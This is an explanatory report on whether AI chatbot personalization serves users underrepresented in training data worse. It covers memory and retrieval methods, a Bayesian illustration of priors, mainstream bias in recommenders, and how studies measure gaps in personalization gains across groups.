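# Does AI personalization work worse for people underrepresented in training data?

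## What does it mean for a chatbot to adapt to one person?

Personalizing a chatbot means using information about a user to adapt the model's output to that user. The information may be a sentence the user typed into a settings page, notes from earlier conversations, or the user's email. The output also depends on what the underlying language model learned from its training text about people who resemble the user, which may serve some people worse than others.

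Two hypothetical users send a chatbot the same request in English, "Make me a meal plan for my week of fasting." One is an office worker in Ohio who wants to lose weight and eats only between noon and eight. The other is an Ethiopian Orthodox Christian woman in Gondar who, during a fast, eats no meat, eggs or dairy and takes nothing until the afternoon. English-language websites have far more writing about diets like the first user's than about what a household in Gondar cooks in Lent. Without more information, a model would probably suggest eggs, yoghurt and grilled chicken inside an eight-hour window. The office worker could follow that plan almost unchanged, but the woman in Gondar couldn't use most of it.

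Now suppose she adds that she is Orthodox. How much this helps depends on what the model learned about her church's fasts, and it might just as easily assume she follows Greek or Russian customs. The hypothesis is that adaptation works worse for underrepresented users, meaning people whose language, culture, group or own life rarely appears in the training data, because the model can infer less about them from the same information. This could be wrong, since she can describe her fast in two sentences and a capable model may need no more than that.

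### Where the first guess comes from

Developers build an assistant in two broad stages. In pretraining, they use a very large collection of text to adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that it gets better at predicting the next word. To predict well, the model has to learn patterns about people as well as grammar. For example, a Milwaukee parish newsletter that mentions Lent is likely to go on to mention a fish fry. In post-training, developers adjust the weights again, using example conversations and people's judgements of which answer is better.

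In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) criticised AI developers for relying on small numbers of crowdworkers, mostly in the United States, for those judgements. In one project they cite, roughly 20 workers supplied 80% of the data. They called the result "implicit personalisation" because the developers had in effect fitted the model to its raters. The criticism concerns practice up to early 2023, and rating pools may have changed since.

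What the model assumes about a user before it has evidence from that user is its prior. Most of it comes from pretraining, though post-training shifts it. Nobody writes the prior down as a list. It appears in defaults, such as the currency in a budget or the ingredients a recipe takes for granted. (Statisticians use the same word for a probability distribution, and one can make the parallel exact.)

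### Four ways to fit a model to a user

The simplest method is to put a description of the user into the prompt, usually in the system prompt, a block of text that the model receives before the conversation. The model conditions its answers on this text, but its weights stay the same. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an experiment comparing methods of personalization, tested a thin and a rich version. The thin version listed demographic facts such as age, gender and employment status. For the rich version, a language model also condensed each person's self-description, past conversations and ratings into a short profile. Custom instructions work the same way, except that users write the text themselves. Researchers also use persona prompting, in which they give the model a description of a person, who need not be a real user, and ask it to answer for or as that person.

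A chatbot with memory uses notes from the user's earlier chats. Software, typically a language model, picks out what seems worth keeping, writes it down, and adds these notes to the prompt in later conversations. The user still gets an ordinary answer, and can often inspect the notes. If the notes leave out that someone observes a fast, later answers can't take it into account.

Retrieval leaves the user's records where they are and searches them when a request arrives. Zhang, Rossi and colleagues (2024), in *Personalization of Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, give a general formula. With the letters simplified, it reads:

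answer = M( P( x, A( Q(x), D, k ) ) )

Here x is the request and D is the stored data about one user. Q turns the request into a search query, and A uses that query to select relevant material from D, where k is typically the number of items to fetch. P combines the request and the selected material into one prompt for the model, M. For the meal plan, the search might find a grocery receipt and last year's conversation about Lent. Selection is necessary because personal archives are large. In *Building Personal Intelligence*, Google's account of its own system, Venkatachary (2026) writes that the Gemini 3 model can handle one million tokens (word fragments) and that a person's emails and photos often exceed this many times over.

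Fine-tuning on feedback changes numbers inside the system instead of the words in the prompt. It takes pairs of answers, each with a record of which one the user preferred, and produces a model, or a small add-on to it, that is more likely to give the preferred sort of answer. The personalized version in *PRISM-X* learns an embedding for each user, a block of numbers as long as ten tokens, and places it before the prompt. Each embedding is a weighted mixture, e = V·w, where V is a bank of components that all users share and w is the user's own set of weights. Training also fits a generic embedding that captures what the users had in common, which the system uses for anyone it has no ratings from.

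That last case is an example of cold start, when a system must serve a user it has little or no evidence about. It arises with every method, since a new user has a blank profile, an empty memory and nothing to retrieve. Zhang and colleagues describe a common fallback: assign the user to a persona, meaning a group of similar users, and adapt to that group. Without such a fallback, the system relies entirely on its prior.

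### What the main assistants do in late 2026

Kirk and colleagues write in *PRISM-X* that deployed systems typically insert information about the user into the system prompt. The companies' documentation is consistent with this.

According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the assistant can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. OpenAI's *Dreaming* says that the 2024 version of memory wrote notes only during a conversation and needed a strong cue, such as an explicit request to remember a trip. In 2025 the company added a background process that gathers context from many chats without being told to, and in June 2026 it began releasing a new system built on that process.

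According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Gemini uses instructions that the user saves and, when the Memory setting is on, insights generated from past chats. Another feature, described in Google's *Personal Intelligence*, draws on Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube if the user connects them. Microsoft says its 365 Copilot can use custom instructions, saved memories and inferences from chat history.

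Anthropic's Claude saves memories as separate topics during a conversation, and on paid plans it can also search old chats by retrieval, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Memory is on by default for individual accounts, but it leaves out sensitive subjects, including health, ethnicity and religious beliefs, unless the user changes that setting. With the default setting, Claude's memory should not include the religion of the woman in Gondar, and she may have to explain her fast again next time. The office worker's diet may also be left out, as health information. Anthropic chose this default for privacy. *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, also from Anthropic, gives the example of a user who changes the setting so that Claude can take a gluten allergy into account in weekly meal planning. By contrast, OpenAI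 warns that ChatGPT's memory can include sensitive information the user shares, and Google states that Gemini may use such information from chats when Memory is on.

None of this documentation mentions fine-tuning a separate model or embedding for each user. OpenAI and Google do train their models on some people's chats, depending on settings the user can change, but that training changes the model everyone shares.

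Availability varies too. In March 2026, Google offered Personal Intelligence only in the United States and only in English. In April, Android Authority reported that Google had extended it to many more countries and to all the languages Gemini supports. Google still lists the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria as exceptions. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* (Keverenge, 2026) reported in November that a newer page, where users can see and correct what Gemini remembers, is officially for adults in the United States with a paid plan. These restrictions create a gap in access, which is a separate matter from how well the features would work for the people excluded.

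### Guessing and asking

An assistant planning meals for a user who is fasting can adapt to her in two ways. In prior-based adaptation, it infers what she wants from her membership of a group or her resemblance to people in the training data. In elicitation-based adaptation, it learns what she wants by asking, or by having her state it or choose between options. For example, it could ask which foods the fast excludes and when she breaks it. Custom instructions such as "keep answers short" and ratings of paired answers are also forms of elicitation. A demographic profile mostly supports prior-based adaptation, even when the user typed it in herself, because the model still has to infer a menu from "Ethiopian, aged 34".

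Memory combines what the user reveals with what the model assumes. OpenAI counts "I live near San Francisco" as an implicit preference, reasoning that the user will want local suggestions. The user stated a fact, and the model inferred the preference. Behaviour leaves even more room for inference. Google (2026) gives the example of someone with hundreds of photos taken at a golf course. Gemini might conclude that this person loves golf, when in fact they go because they love their son, who plays. The photos are evidence about this user, but interpreting them requires an assumption about why people usually go to golf courses, which comes from the prior. Google's remedy is for the user to say "I don't like golf". This is elicitation, but it happens after the inference and only if the user initiates it.

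Answering questions takes effort from the user, and the system may not act on the reply. Venkatachary lists among Gemini's known faults that it can recommend a steakhouse a week after a user has said they don't usually eat steak. Asking also doesn't remove the prior. After the woman in Gondar has explained her rules, the model still has to turn them into seven days of dishes she can buy the ingredients for, and it relies mostly on its training to do so.

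### Who counts as underrepresented

A person's language and culture can each be underrepresented in training data, separately from the other. A low-resource language is one with little digital text available for training, and the model may work less well for its speakers from their first message. A lawyer in Lagos may work entirely in English, the best-covered language, but live among customs, prices and family obligations that English-language text describes much less fully than those of London. An Icelandic speaker is closer to the opposite case, because the language is small but daily life resembles that of neighbouring countries that are widely described.

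Within one country, some social groups write less than others or appear mainly in text written by outsiders. Roma in Hungary and Hmong families in Minnesota are plausible examples. Individuals can also be underrepresented. Training data may include a newspaper columnist's opinions under their name, but most people have published little and nobody has written about them, so a model can only infer their views from those of similar people. These kinds of underrepresentation overlap but need different remedies. More Amharic text might improve answers for Amharic speakers overall, but it would add nothing about a particular woman who has never posted online.

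Counting text by group also misses people who are unlike the well-covered groups they belong to. One example is a Texas cattle rancher who is a vegetarian. The training data contains plenty of text about Texans, ranchers and Americans, and that text suggests he eats beef. His is an anti-stereotypical preference, meaning one that goes against what people commonly assume about his group. A model that has learned a great deal about those groups may guess wrong about him with more confidence.

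### Bad personalization or just a worse model?

The effect of personalization is the difference between two answers to the same person, one produced with information about her and one without. A poor answer to an underrepresented user is not enough to show poor personalization, because the model may serve her worse for other reasons. If the woman in Gondar writes in Amharic and the model's Amharic is clumsy, her meal plan will be worse than the office worker's even if the assistant remembers everything about her and uses all of it.

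A person can get worse answers than someone else even when personalization helps her more. Her generic plan might be nearly useless and improve enormously once she describes the fast, yet still be worse than the office worker's. Or both might start with equally good generic plans, and then his profile improves his plan while hers changes nothing. The hypothesis predicts the second pattern, but a study that scores only the final answers can't distinguish it from the first, because she ends up with the worse plan in both.

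The same caution applies to research on related questions, such as whether a model can predict a population's survey answers or describe a country's customs. Cultural knowledge is relevant, because a model whose training data didn't cover the rules of the Ethiopian fast will struggle to plan meals around them without help. But a model that can state the rules may still suggest she eat yoghurt, because nothing prompted it to apply them to her.

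## Why would thin training data make adaptation worse?

Thin training data could harm adaptation through three channels. They differ in how long the harm lasts, which helps in telling them apart.

One is a wrong prior, which the woman in Gondar would meet in the first reply, before she has explained anything.

The model may also misread what a user tells it. How people express a preference depends partly on the norms of politeness they learned. Someone who answers a draft with "It is fine, thank you" may be pleased, or she may be complaining as openly as she considers polite. If few people in the training data complain this way, a model will probably mistake the complaint for approval every time.

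The model may also interpret a user's preference correctly but lack the language skills or knowledge to act on it. For example, it could have her fasting rules in its notes but suggest lentil soup every day for a week because its training data included few other dishes that fit them. It could also plan a good menu but write it in poor Amharic.

### Weighing assumptions against evidence

A standard formula from Bayesian statistics shows how a prior and a user's own signals combine. Imagine an assistant that comments on people's writing, where each user wants a certain bluntness between 0 (very gentle) and 10 (brutal). The assistant estimates that number as follows:

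estimate = w × (mean of the evidence) + (1 − w) × (prior mean)

w = n / (n + σ²/τ²)

The prior mean is how blunt the assistant expects a user to want it to be before any reactions. The assistant turns each reaction into a number on the scale, and the mean of the evidence is the average of the n reactions so far. σ² is the variance of those numbers around the user's true preference, so it measures how noisy a single reaction is. τ² is the variance the assistant expects in true preferences across users, so a small τ² means it assumes users are much alike. The weight w starts at 0, when the estimate is just the prior mean, and approaches 1 as reactions accumulate. The prior carries as much weight as σ²/τ² reactions.

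The less information a language model has about a user, the more its answer depends on assumptions about people in general. The calculation above is an idealized version of this trade-off, since a language model doesn't keep a running average or compute w, and few preferences fit on a scale from 0 to 10.

Let σ² be 4, so that a single reaction is typically off by 2 points, and let τ² be 1 and the prior mean 6. The prior is then worth four reactions. A user who really wants 6 gets the right treatment from the start. Another user wants 2, and with no evidence the assistant puts her at 6 as well. After four reactions w is 4/8, and the estimate is ½ × 2 + ½ × 6 = 4. After sixteen reactions w is 16/20 and the estimate is 2.8. (These figures are averages, since any one run of reactions will be a little high or low.)

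The assistant's confidence in its initial assumption matters as much as the assumption itself. With τ² = 1, the prior implies that only about one person in 30,000 wants a 2 or less. With τ² = 4, it implies about one in 44, the prior carries only as much weight as a single reaction, and the estimate reaches 2.8 after four reactions instead of sixteen. The prior mean is equally wrong in both cases, so overconfidence causes much of the harm. The wider prior makes the estimate less accurate for the user who wants 6. After four reactions, the typical error for her is 0.8 points with the wide prior and 0.5 with the narrow one, because the wide prior gives more weight to the noise in her reactions.

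This exposes a weak point in the hypothesis. An ideal reasoner with little data about a group would be unsure about its members, and would therefore learn quickly from each of them. A wrong prior does lasting damage only if the model fills the gap with assumptions from better-covered groups and holds them just as firmly. (The vegetarian rancher suffers from an overconfident prior too, although text about his group is plentiful.)

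Suppose the assistant also mistakes the second user's polite complaints for mild approval, and so reads every reaction as 1.5 points blunter than she meant it. The evidence then averages 3.5 instead of 2. The estimate is 4.75 after four reactions and 4 after sixteen, and it never falls below 3.5 on average, because the assistant misreads each new reaction in the same way.

| User | No reactions | 4 | 16 | Unlimited |
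|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants 6, τ² = 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Wants 2, τ² = 1 | 6 | 4 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Wants 2, τ² = 4 | 6 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2 |
| Wants 2, τ² = 1, misread by +1.5 | 6 | 4.75 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Wants 6, τ² = 1, misread by +1.5 | 6 | 6.75 | 7.2 | 7.5 |

### What should happen as the history grows?

If the only fault is a wrong prior, the gap between the two users closes as their histories grow. The user who wants 2 also gains more from personalization, because the error for her falls from 4 points to 0.8 over sixteen reactions, while the other user had no error to remove. This is the opposite of the hypothesis in its simplest form.

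The hypothesis does better when the assistant has only a label to go on. Learning that a user belongs to some group shifts the prior mean. If the training data described her group well, the mean might move from 6 to nearly 2 at once. If they didn't, it stays near 6 or moves to a stereotype. A wrong prior therefore predicts that a demographic profile will help some users much more than others, and that personal history will let the rest catch up. (Whether it is a group's size or its specificity that matters is a question for the studies within single countries.)

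With a constant misreading, the gap narrows while evidence replaces the wrong prior, then stops narrowing before it closes. Where the prior was right, history makes the estimate worse, as the last row of the table shows. The gap lasts only if the model misreads one group more than another, since an error common to everyone would leave all users equally badly off. A random misreading acts like a larger σ² and only slows learning. With σ² at 16, the second user needs sixteen reactions instead of four to reach an estimate of 4.

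A missing skill also leaves a gap that more history with the user can't close. If the assistant's Amharic is too clumsy for tact and its gentlest comment comes out at 4, its estimate of what the user wants may keep improving after her fourth reaction, but its comments won't. The gap may even widen if other users' answers keep getting better. This looks much like a constant misreading of the user. One way to tell the two problems apart is to ask the model to describe what she wants, since a model that misreads her will get the description wrong, while one that lacks the skill will get it right and then fail to deliver.

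All of this assumes that a model makes use of a longer history, and there is some evidence against that. *Beyond Utility* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested seven language models on lists of 20 items, each containing one that the user later chose. With no history, the models did no better than chance at picking that item for beauty products and sports equipment. They did clearly better than chance for films and musicians, so what they had learned in training was useful there. One or two items of history were enough for the best models to beat older recommenders. After that the improvement slowed, and accuracy often peaked at fewer than ten items, while the older recommenders needed longer histories to peak. Two small models got worse at films when given any history, possibly because it conflicted with what they had learned in training.

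If an assistant stopped learning after ten reactions, the user who wants 2 would stay at about 3.1, and even a wrong prior would leave a permanent gap. Jiang and colleagues didn't test whether the plateau hurts unusual users more. They used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, and current models may handle long histories better.

### Mainstream bias in recommender systems

Recommender systems, which pick films or products for each user, had a version of this problem before chatbots did. Many use collaborative filtering, which predicts what a person will like from the behaviour of people with similar tastes. A person with few similar users tends to get worse predictions, which researchers call mainstream bias. This research is about personalization itself, but in a different kind of system. It also concerns people with unusual tastes, who may well be typical in other ways, such as the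 language they speak and where they live.

Zhu and Caverlee (2022), in *Fighting Mainstream Bias in Recommender Systems via Local Fine Tuning*, measured how mainstream each user of a film-rating dataset was. For their simplest measure, they compared each user with every other user, divided the number of films both liked by the number either liked, and averaged the results. They sorted users into fifths by this measure and scored each user's top 20 recommendations with NDCG@20, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when films the user liked appear near the top. The average score rose with each fifth, from 0.2056 for the least mainstream users to 0.4566 for the most mainstream. With three other measures, based on outlier detection, the most mainstream fifth again scored more than twice as high as the least mainstream. The pattern was similar with other algorithms and with data from Yelp and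 Epinions.

The size of the gap depends on what counts as mainstream. When Zhu and Caverlee simulated a population with known niche users, the best of their four measures was 73% accurate at identifying them and the worst 31%. In a doctoral thesis, *Metric Optimization and Mainstream Bias Mitigation in Recommender Systems*, Li (2023) compared the same four measures and found that one person could be mainstream on one and niche on another. Li instead called users mainstream if an ordinary recommender already served them well. This is practical for deciding whom to help, but it makes part of the gap true by definition. Measuring how much users' likes overlap is also flawed, because a user who has liked only a few films will overlap little with anyone, whatever her taste, so some of the gap that Zhu and Caverlee found may come from short histories.

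*Countering Mainstream Bias via End-to-End Adaptive Local Learning* (Pan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why recommendation algorithms favour typical users. First, data from people with different tastes doesn't help predict what a niche user likes, and can make the predictions worse. Second, the system learns niche users' tastes more slowly. In one experiment, its recommendations for the most mainstream fifth of users were best after about 60 passes through the training data, while those for the least mainstream fifth took nearly 300. A developer who stops training when the average score looks good will therefore stop too early for niche users.

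Pan and colleagues built a system to correct both faults, and it raised scores for every fifth of users on all three datasets. On the film data, the score rose from 0.2354 to 0.2746 for the least mainstream users and from 0.4546 to 0.4734 for the most mainstream, so the gap narrowed a little. On the other two datasets, Yelp reviews and Amazon's CDs and vinyl, the most mainstream users gained more points than the least mainstream, so the gap widened.

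Richer evidence about each person seems to help more. *Leave No User Behind* (Li, Urbano and Hanjalic, 2021) compared a classic algorithm that uses only star ratings with one that also uses people's written reviews. Adding reviews helped most for the users whose predictions had been worst. Some of that improvement is luck, since the users with the worst predictions in one run are likely to get better ones in the next. To check for this, Li and colleagues retrained the ratings-only algorithm, and it improved these users' predictions less than adding reviews did. This fits the formula, in which good evidence about the individual reduces the weight of assumptions about everyone else. A further change, designed to preserve what was distinctive about each user, improved predictions for the middle 80% but made them slightly worse for the tenth who had been hardest to predict.

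These studies mostly measure final quality. Showing everyone the same list of the most popular films would also suit mainstream users better, so part of the gap would exist without any personalization. The studies make the hypothesis plausible for systems that rely on data from similar users, but they give less reason to expect the same from an assistant that can ask the user questions.

### Do language models repeat the pattern?

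A language model can recommend a film without any data on other viewers because its training text discusses films. That text also affects the model's assumptions. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' judgements of how popular things are with how often those things appear in OLMo's training text, which is open to inspection. The judgements followed frequency in that text more closely than popularity on Wikipedia, including for obscure subjects. It is unclear how much a model's judgements of popularity affect its judgements of what one person wants, which is a different task.

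Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Long Tail*, tried to separate two kinds of scarcity. An item can be rare in the data used to train a recommender, or rare in the underlying language model's prior, meaning that the model seldom recommends it before training on that data. They estimated the second kind by counting which items the model recommended before it had learned from any real user's choices. They then fine-tuned the model on the recommendation data and scored it on four groups of items, divided by whether they were common or rare in the data and in the prior. It did best on items common in both, and only a little worse on items rare in the prior alone. It did worst on items rare in the data, especially those common in the prior.

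This counts against a simple version of the hypothesis, in which performance stays poor on anything pretraining covers thinly. But the formula would also lead us to expect a similar result, since the prior matters little when evidence is plentiful, and the film data alone contained about 940,000 sequences of choices. A new chatbot user supplies no such evidence. The language model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, is also small and old by now. *Taming the Long Tail* covers only items, because the recommenders it tested have no explicit representation of users.

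Several other studies have tested whether language models favor popular items. In *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems*, Lichtenberg, Buchholz and Schwöbel (2024) took the average log popularity of the films recommended to each user and subtracted that of the films the user had watched. A score of zero means the two sets of films were equally popular on this measure, and a higher score means the recommendations were more popular. GPT-4 scored 0.392 and Claude 2.1 scored 0.377, compared with 0.630 and 0.957 for two forms of collaborative filtering, an older method. GPT-3.5 scored 0.682, between the two.

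A recommender can have low popularity bias and still personalize badly. Films chosen at random scored −4.020, meaning they were far more obscure than what people watch, and almost nobody wanted them. GPT-4 put a film the user had watched into its top ten for only 8% of users, while the better of the older methods did so for 41%. That method could use everyone's ratings, while GPT-4 was given only one person's history.

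Jiang and colleagues also found that language models recommended more niche items than most older systems did, and that these recommendations were often correct. On music data, GPT-4o was both more accurate than the older systems and less biased toward hits. But *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025) compared the models' errors on common and uncommon items and concluded that popularity bias remained.

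Much of this evidence concerns rare items rather than rare users. A retired teacher in Ohio who loves silent films wants obscure items, but the training data covers people like him in detail. A teenager in Addis Ababa may want the number one song in Ethiopia, which barely appears in English-language text. Studies of rare items are relevant to her mainly as evidence of missing skill, because a model can't recommend a song it has no data on. They provide little evidence about whether the model will misjudge her tastes.

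*When LLM-Based User Profiling Adds Value in Production Streaming Recommendation* (Sabouri, Hamidian and colleagues, 2026) looks at how language models describe users, which is closer to what an assistant's memory does. It compares two main ways of representing 10,000 users of a streaming service: a numerical average of the descriptions of everything the person had watched, and a summary of the person's tastes written by a language model. For people who went back to titles they had watched before, the top ten recommendations based on the summary included 32% fewer of the titles they watched next than those based on the average. For the 1,761 people who watched only new titles, the summary-based recommendations included about 19% more in the top ten, a difference that could be chance, and about 10% more in the top hundred, which was statistically significant.

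The written summaries also pulled recommendations toward popular titles, and the share of the catalogue that appeared in anybody's top ten fell by about 80%. Sabouri and colleagues suggest that language models have richer associations for titles that people write about a lot, so the summaries drift toward them, but they didn't test this. The result is compatible with the lower popularity bias that Lichtenberg and colleagues found, because their baseline was collaborative filtering, which learns directly from what the crowd watches. The baseline here was an average of descriptions, which starts from what one person watched.

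A summary that drifts toward familiar themes gives extra weight to the prior in the formula. That helps people whose viewing history is a poor guide to what they will watch next, and it hurts people whose history is a good guide. A viewer who keeps rewatching obscure films would seem to have the most to lose from such a summary. But Sabouri and colleagues divided users by whether they repeated themselves, not by how unusual their tastes were, so their results average her in with everyone who rewatches hits.

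## How can unequal personalization be measured?

Researchers can miss unequal personalization if they sort people into the wrong groups, as may have happened with the viewer who rewatches obscure films, or if they score only the final answers.

In a hypothetical example, an assistant chooses between two versions of each answer, and its score is the percentage of cases in which it picks the version the user would have picked. For group A, it scores 70 with no information about the user and 80 with a profile. For group B, it scores 55 with no information and 67 with a profile.

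The personalization gain is the quality of the personalized output minus the quality of the generic output for the same user. Here it averages 10 points in group A and 12 in group B. The level gap is the difference between the groups in final quality, and the gain gap is the difference between them in personalization gain. Subtracting B from A each time gives:

level gap with profiles = level gap without profiles + gain gap

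13 = 15 + (−2)

Profiles helped group B more, but its members still get much worse answers. Someone who scored only the personalized answers would find a 13-point gap and might blame personalization, even though personalization narrowed it. The hypothesis predicts a positive gain gap, and calculating that gap requires scoring generic answers for each group as well.

*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of baseline. It compares the breadth of personalized and generic answers to two requests for advice, one about stress at work and one about earning extra money. Of 40 personas, 33 got a narrower answer than the generic one, and the narrowing varied with demographic attributes. This comparison only measures change, though, and a narrower answer could be better if it leaves out things the person would never do.

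### How much room was there to improve?

People don't always give the same answer twice, which limits how well any system can match their choices. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), 1,052 American adults answered the same survey questions twice, two weeks apart, and gave the same answer 79.5% of the time. A language model given only their demographics predicted 60.4% of their answers, barely more than the 59.3% expected from always guessing the most common answer. Given a two-hour interview and other survey answers, it reached 72.8%. The study tested survey simulation, not personalization, but it shows why accuracy should be compared with people's own consistency. The richer information added 12.4 points, about 65% of the 19.1-point gap between the model's demographics-only accuracy and that consistency.

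In the invented example, suppose people in both groups repeat their own choices 85% of the time. The profile gained 10 of a possible 15 points for group A (67%) and 12 of a possible 30 for group B (40%), so group B gained more points but a smaller share of what was possible. If people in group B repeat their choices only 71% of the time, the profile gained 12 of a possible 16 points for them (75%), so they gained both more points and a larger share. Because the comparison depends on how often people repeat their own choices, researchers have to measure that rate separately in each group.

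(The repeat rate is a benchmark and not a strict limit. Someone who picks the shorter answer nine times in ten will repeat her choice only 82% of the time, but a system that always guesses "shorter" will be right 90% of the time.)

The study itself can also lower the ceiling. If a clumsy translation confuses people in group B, their answers become less consistent, and the assistant appears to have used up more of the available room. Reporting the gain both in points and as a share of the room is safer. Suitable data are scarce outside the United States. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) uses the Twin-2K-500 dataset, in which 2,058 people repeated 17 experimental tasks, but they are all American, like Park and colleagues' participants.

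### How well does the model know a group?

The hypothesis is that personalization works worse for some groups because the training data contains too little about them, so a test also needs to measure what the model has learned about each group. Without that measure, researchers can't rule out other reasons why one group benefits less from personalization, such as having less practice with chatbots.

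The measure closest to the supposed cause is a group's share of the training text, which researchers can calculate without running the model. But most companies don't publish their training data, and a web page's language is much easier to identify than its author's ethnicity or income. Researchers also can't easily separate what Roma people, for example, wrote from what outsiders wrote about them. *Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities* (2026) uses a rough version of this measure, comparing languages that dominate pretraining, such as English, with low-resource ones, such as Estonian.

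Researchers can also test the model's knowledge of a group, for example by asking which foods the Ethiopian Orthodox fast excludes or by having the model predict the group's survey answers. This works with commercial models whose training data are secret, and it catches cases where the model learned little about a group despite plenty of text. But the score depends on how the prompt is written. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) had five models answer 100 opinion questions as members of eight American demographic groups, then measured how far the answers were from those of real people. Presenting the persona as an interview, or signalling it with a name, brought the answers closer to real ones. OLMo-2-7B also did better than Llama-3.3-70B, which is ten times its size, though it seems unlikely that the smaller model had learned more about Americans.

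Recognition tests measure only whether a model can tell what group a user belongs to or, for an individual, who the person is. They are easy to run and score, but a model can recognize a group without adapting to it. In *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026), two speech models correctly identified both adults and children from their voices at least three quarters of the time, but still strongly favoured answers suited to children, even when the speaker was an adult.

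A further option is to measure how well the model predicts text that members of the group wrote. For a text made up of tokens t₁, t₂ and so on, the prediction error in bits is:

error = −Σ log₂ p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token based on the ones before it. The lower these probabilities, the higher the total. This measure needs no questionnaire and captures vocabulary, style and subject matter together. It requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services withhold, and text that wasn't in the model's training data.

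Comparing error across languages is difficult because the result depends on the unit used for averaging. Averaging per token favours languages that the model splits into many small pieces, and averaging per byte favours Amharic, whose characters take three bytes each where English letters take one. Comparing the total error on translations of the same passage avoids both problems, though a translation isn't really the group's own text. Low error can also mislead, because a model may easily predict the English that the lawyer in Lagos writes while it has little information about her family obligations.

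None of these measures is good enough alone. If they rank the groups in the same order, researchers can be more confident in that order.

### Who decides whether an answer is better?

Asking users to rate answers is expensive, so researchers often use a language model as the judge. Many of the judge's errors cancel out of the gain gap. If it marks every Amharic answer down by five points, the generic and personalized answers both lose five and the gain stays the same. If it overrates every personalized answer by five points, both groups' gains rise by five and the gap stays the same. The measured gap is wrong only when the judge overrates the benefit of personalization more for one group than for another.

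There is good evidence that language models used as judges overrate personalized answers in general. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) started from real English-language conversations and had three annotators decide which facts about each user were relevant to a new request. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then answered each request with and without those facts. The annotators rated 54.6% of the personalized answers no better than the generic ones. On average, they slightly preferred the personalized answers from the two proprietary models, but for some open models they rated the personalized answers worse than the generic ones. Every language model used as a judge rated the personalized answers higher than the annotators did.

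Several of the open models rated answers higher when they explicitly mentioned a fact about the user, as in "Given your interest in machine learning". Such mentions made little difference to the human annotators. The best judge's ratings correlated with the human ratings at about 0.37, while the annotators' ratings correlated with one another at only 0.325. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because an average of several people's ratings is easier to predict than one person's. The annotators were also rating answers meant for someone else.

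Zhang and colleagues didn't compare groups of users, so it is unclear whether the overrating would distort a gain gap, though it plausibly could. An assistant might mention the Gondar woman's Orthodox faith in every answer but never mention the office worker's religion. A judge that rewards such mentions would then exaggerate how much personalization helps the woman in Gondar.

*UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring a gain gap. It uses 1,000 requests from the logs of a large Chinese assistant, each with a profile of the user made up of seven coarse labels, such as age, region, schooling and phone price. Seven assistants answered each request with and without the profile. The judge was a model trained on cases where users had asked for a new answer and were assumed to prefer it to the earlier one.

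The judge's preferences also depended on whether it could see the user's profile. It preferred the generic answer in 62.5% of comparisons without the profile and 54.8% with it. Scrambling the profile undid 57% of that change. A judge without the profile therefore underrates personalization here, but some of the change comes from having any profile to read, even a scrambled one.

With the true profile, the judge preferred the personalized answer in 45.2% of all comparisons, but only 40.2% for rural users and 37.3% for light AI users. By this measure, personalization usually made answers worse, and did so more often for these two groups. This result is about personalization itself, but it is weak evidence for the hypothesis because Hong and colleagues didn't measure how well the assistants knew rural users. In a separate test, the judge agreed with users' preferences 82% of the time, about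 as often as human annotators did, but it could have been less accurate for rural people.

Other differences between users were larger. The personalized answer won 62.8% of the time for people who often rate answers and 38.1% for those who rarely do. It won 50.2% of the time at the start of a conversation and 41.2% when there was earlier dialogue. A comparison between groups with different lengths of history could therefore show a gap in gains from personalization that is unrelated to who they are.

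### How does the model learn who the user is?

Researchers who test how a model treats a group have to signal that the user belongs to that group. Two studies from January 2026 show that the choice of signal can determine the result.

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million prompts asking for advice on health, salaries and the law. They used a first name, an explicit note in the assistant's memory, or an earlier conversation by a real person to signal that the user was Black or White. They also rewrote the questions in African American English. For each prompt, they measured how much the model's answer differed from the one it gave without the signal.

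Changes in the answers correlated at about 0.66 across different signals for the same group and about 0.98 across groups for the same signal, so the kind of signal mattered more than the group. In eight of nine combinations of model and task, two signals led to opposite conclusions about which race got the more favourable answers. Some of the 0.98 correlation may come from the note itself, since adding any note to a prompt can change the answer. A neutral note of the same length would be a fairer baseline than no note.

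*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) tested six signals on seven models and found correlations between signals of 0.91 to 0.96. These results are compatible with the 0.66 that Tonneau and colleagues found, because Weeber and colleagues correlated the answers themselves, which depend mostly on the question, while Tonneau and colleagues correlated the changes in answers. Levels and gains differ in the same way, so two signals can agree closely on levels and much less on gains.

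Weeber and colleagues also checked 24 combinations of task and demographic attribute for significant differences between groups. They found differences in 20 combinations when the user stated the attribute outright, nine when they used real chat histories, and one when they put a name in the system prompt. Explicit statements are the easiest signal to study, but tests that rely on them may overestimate how much a model adapts to people who never describe themselves that way.

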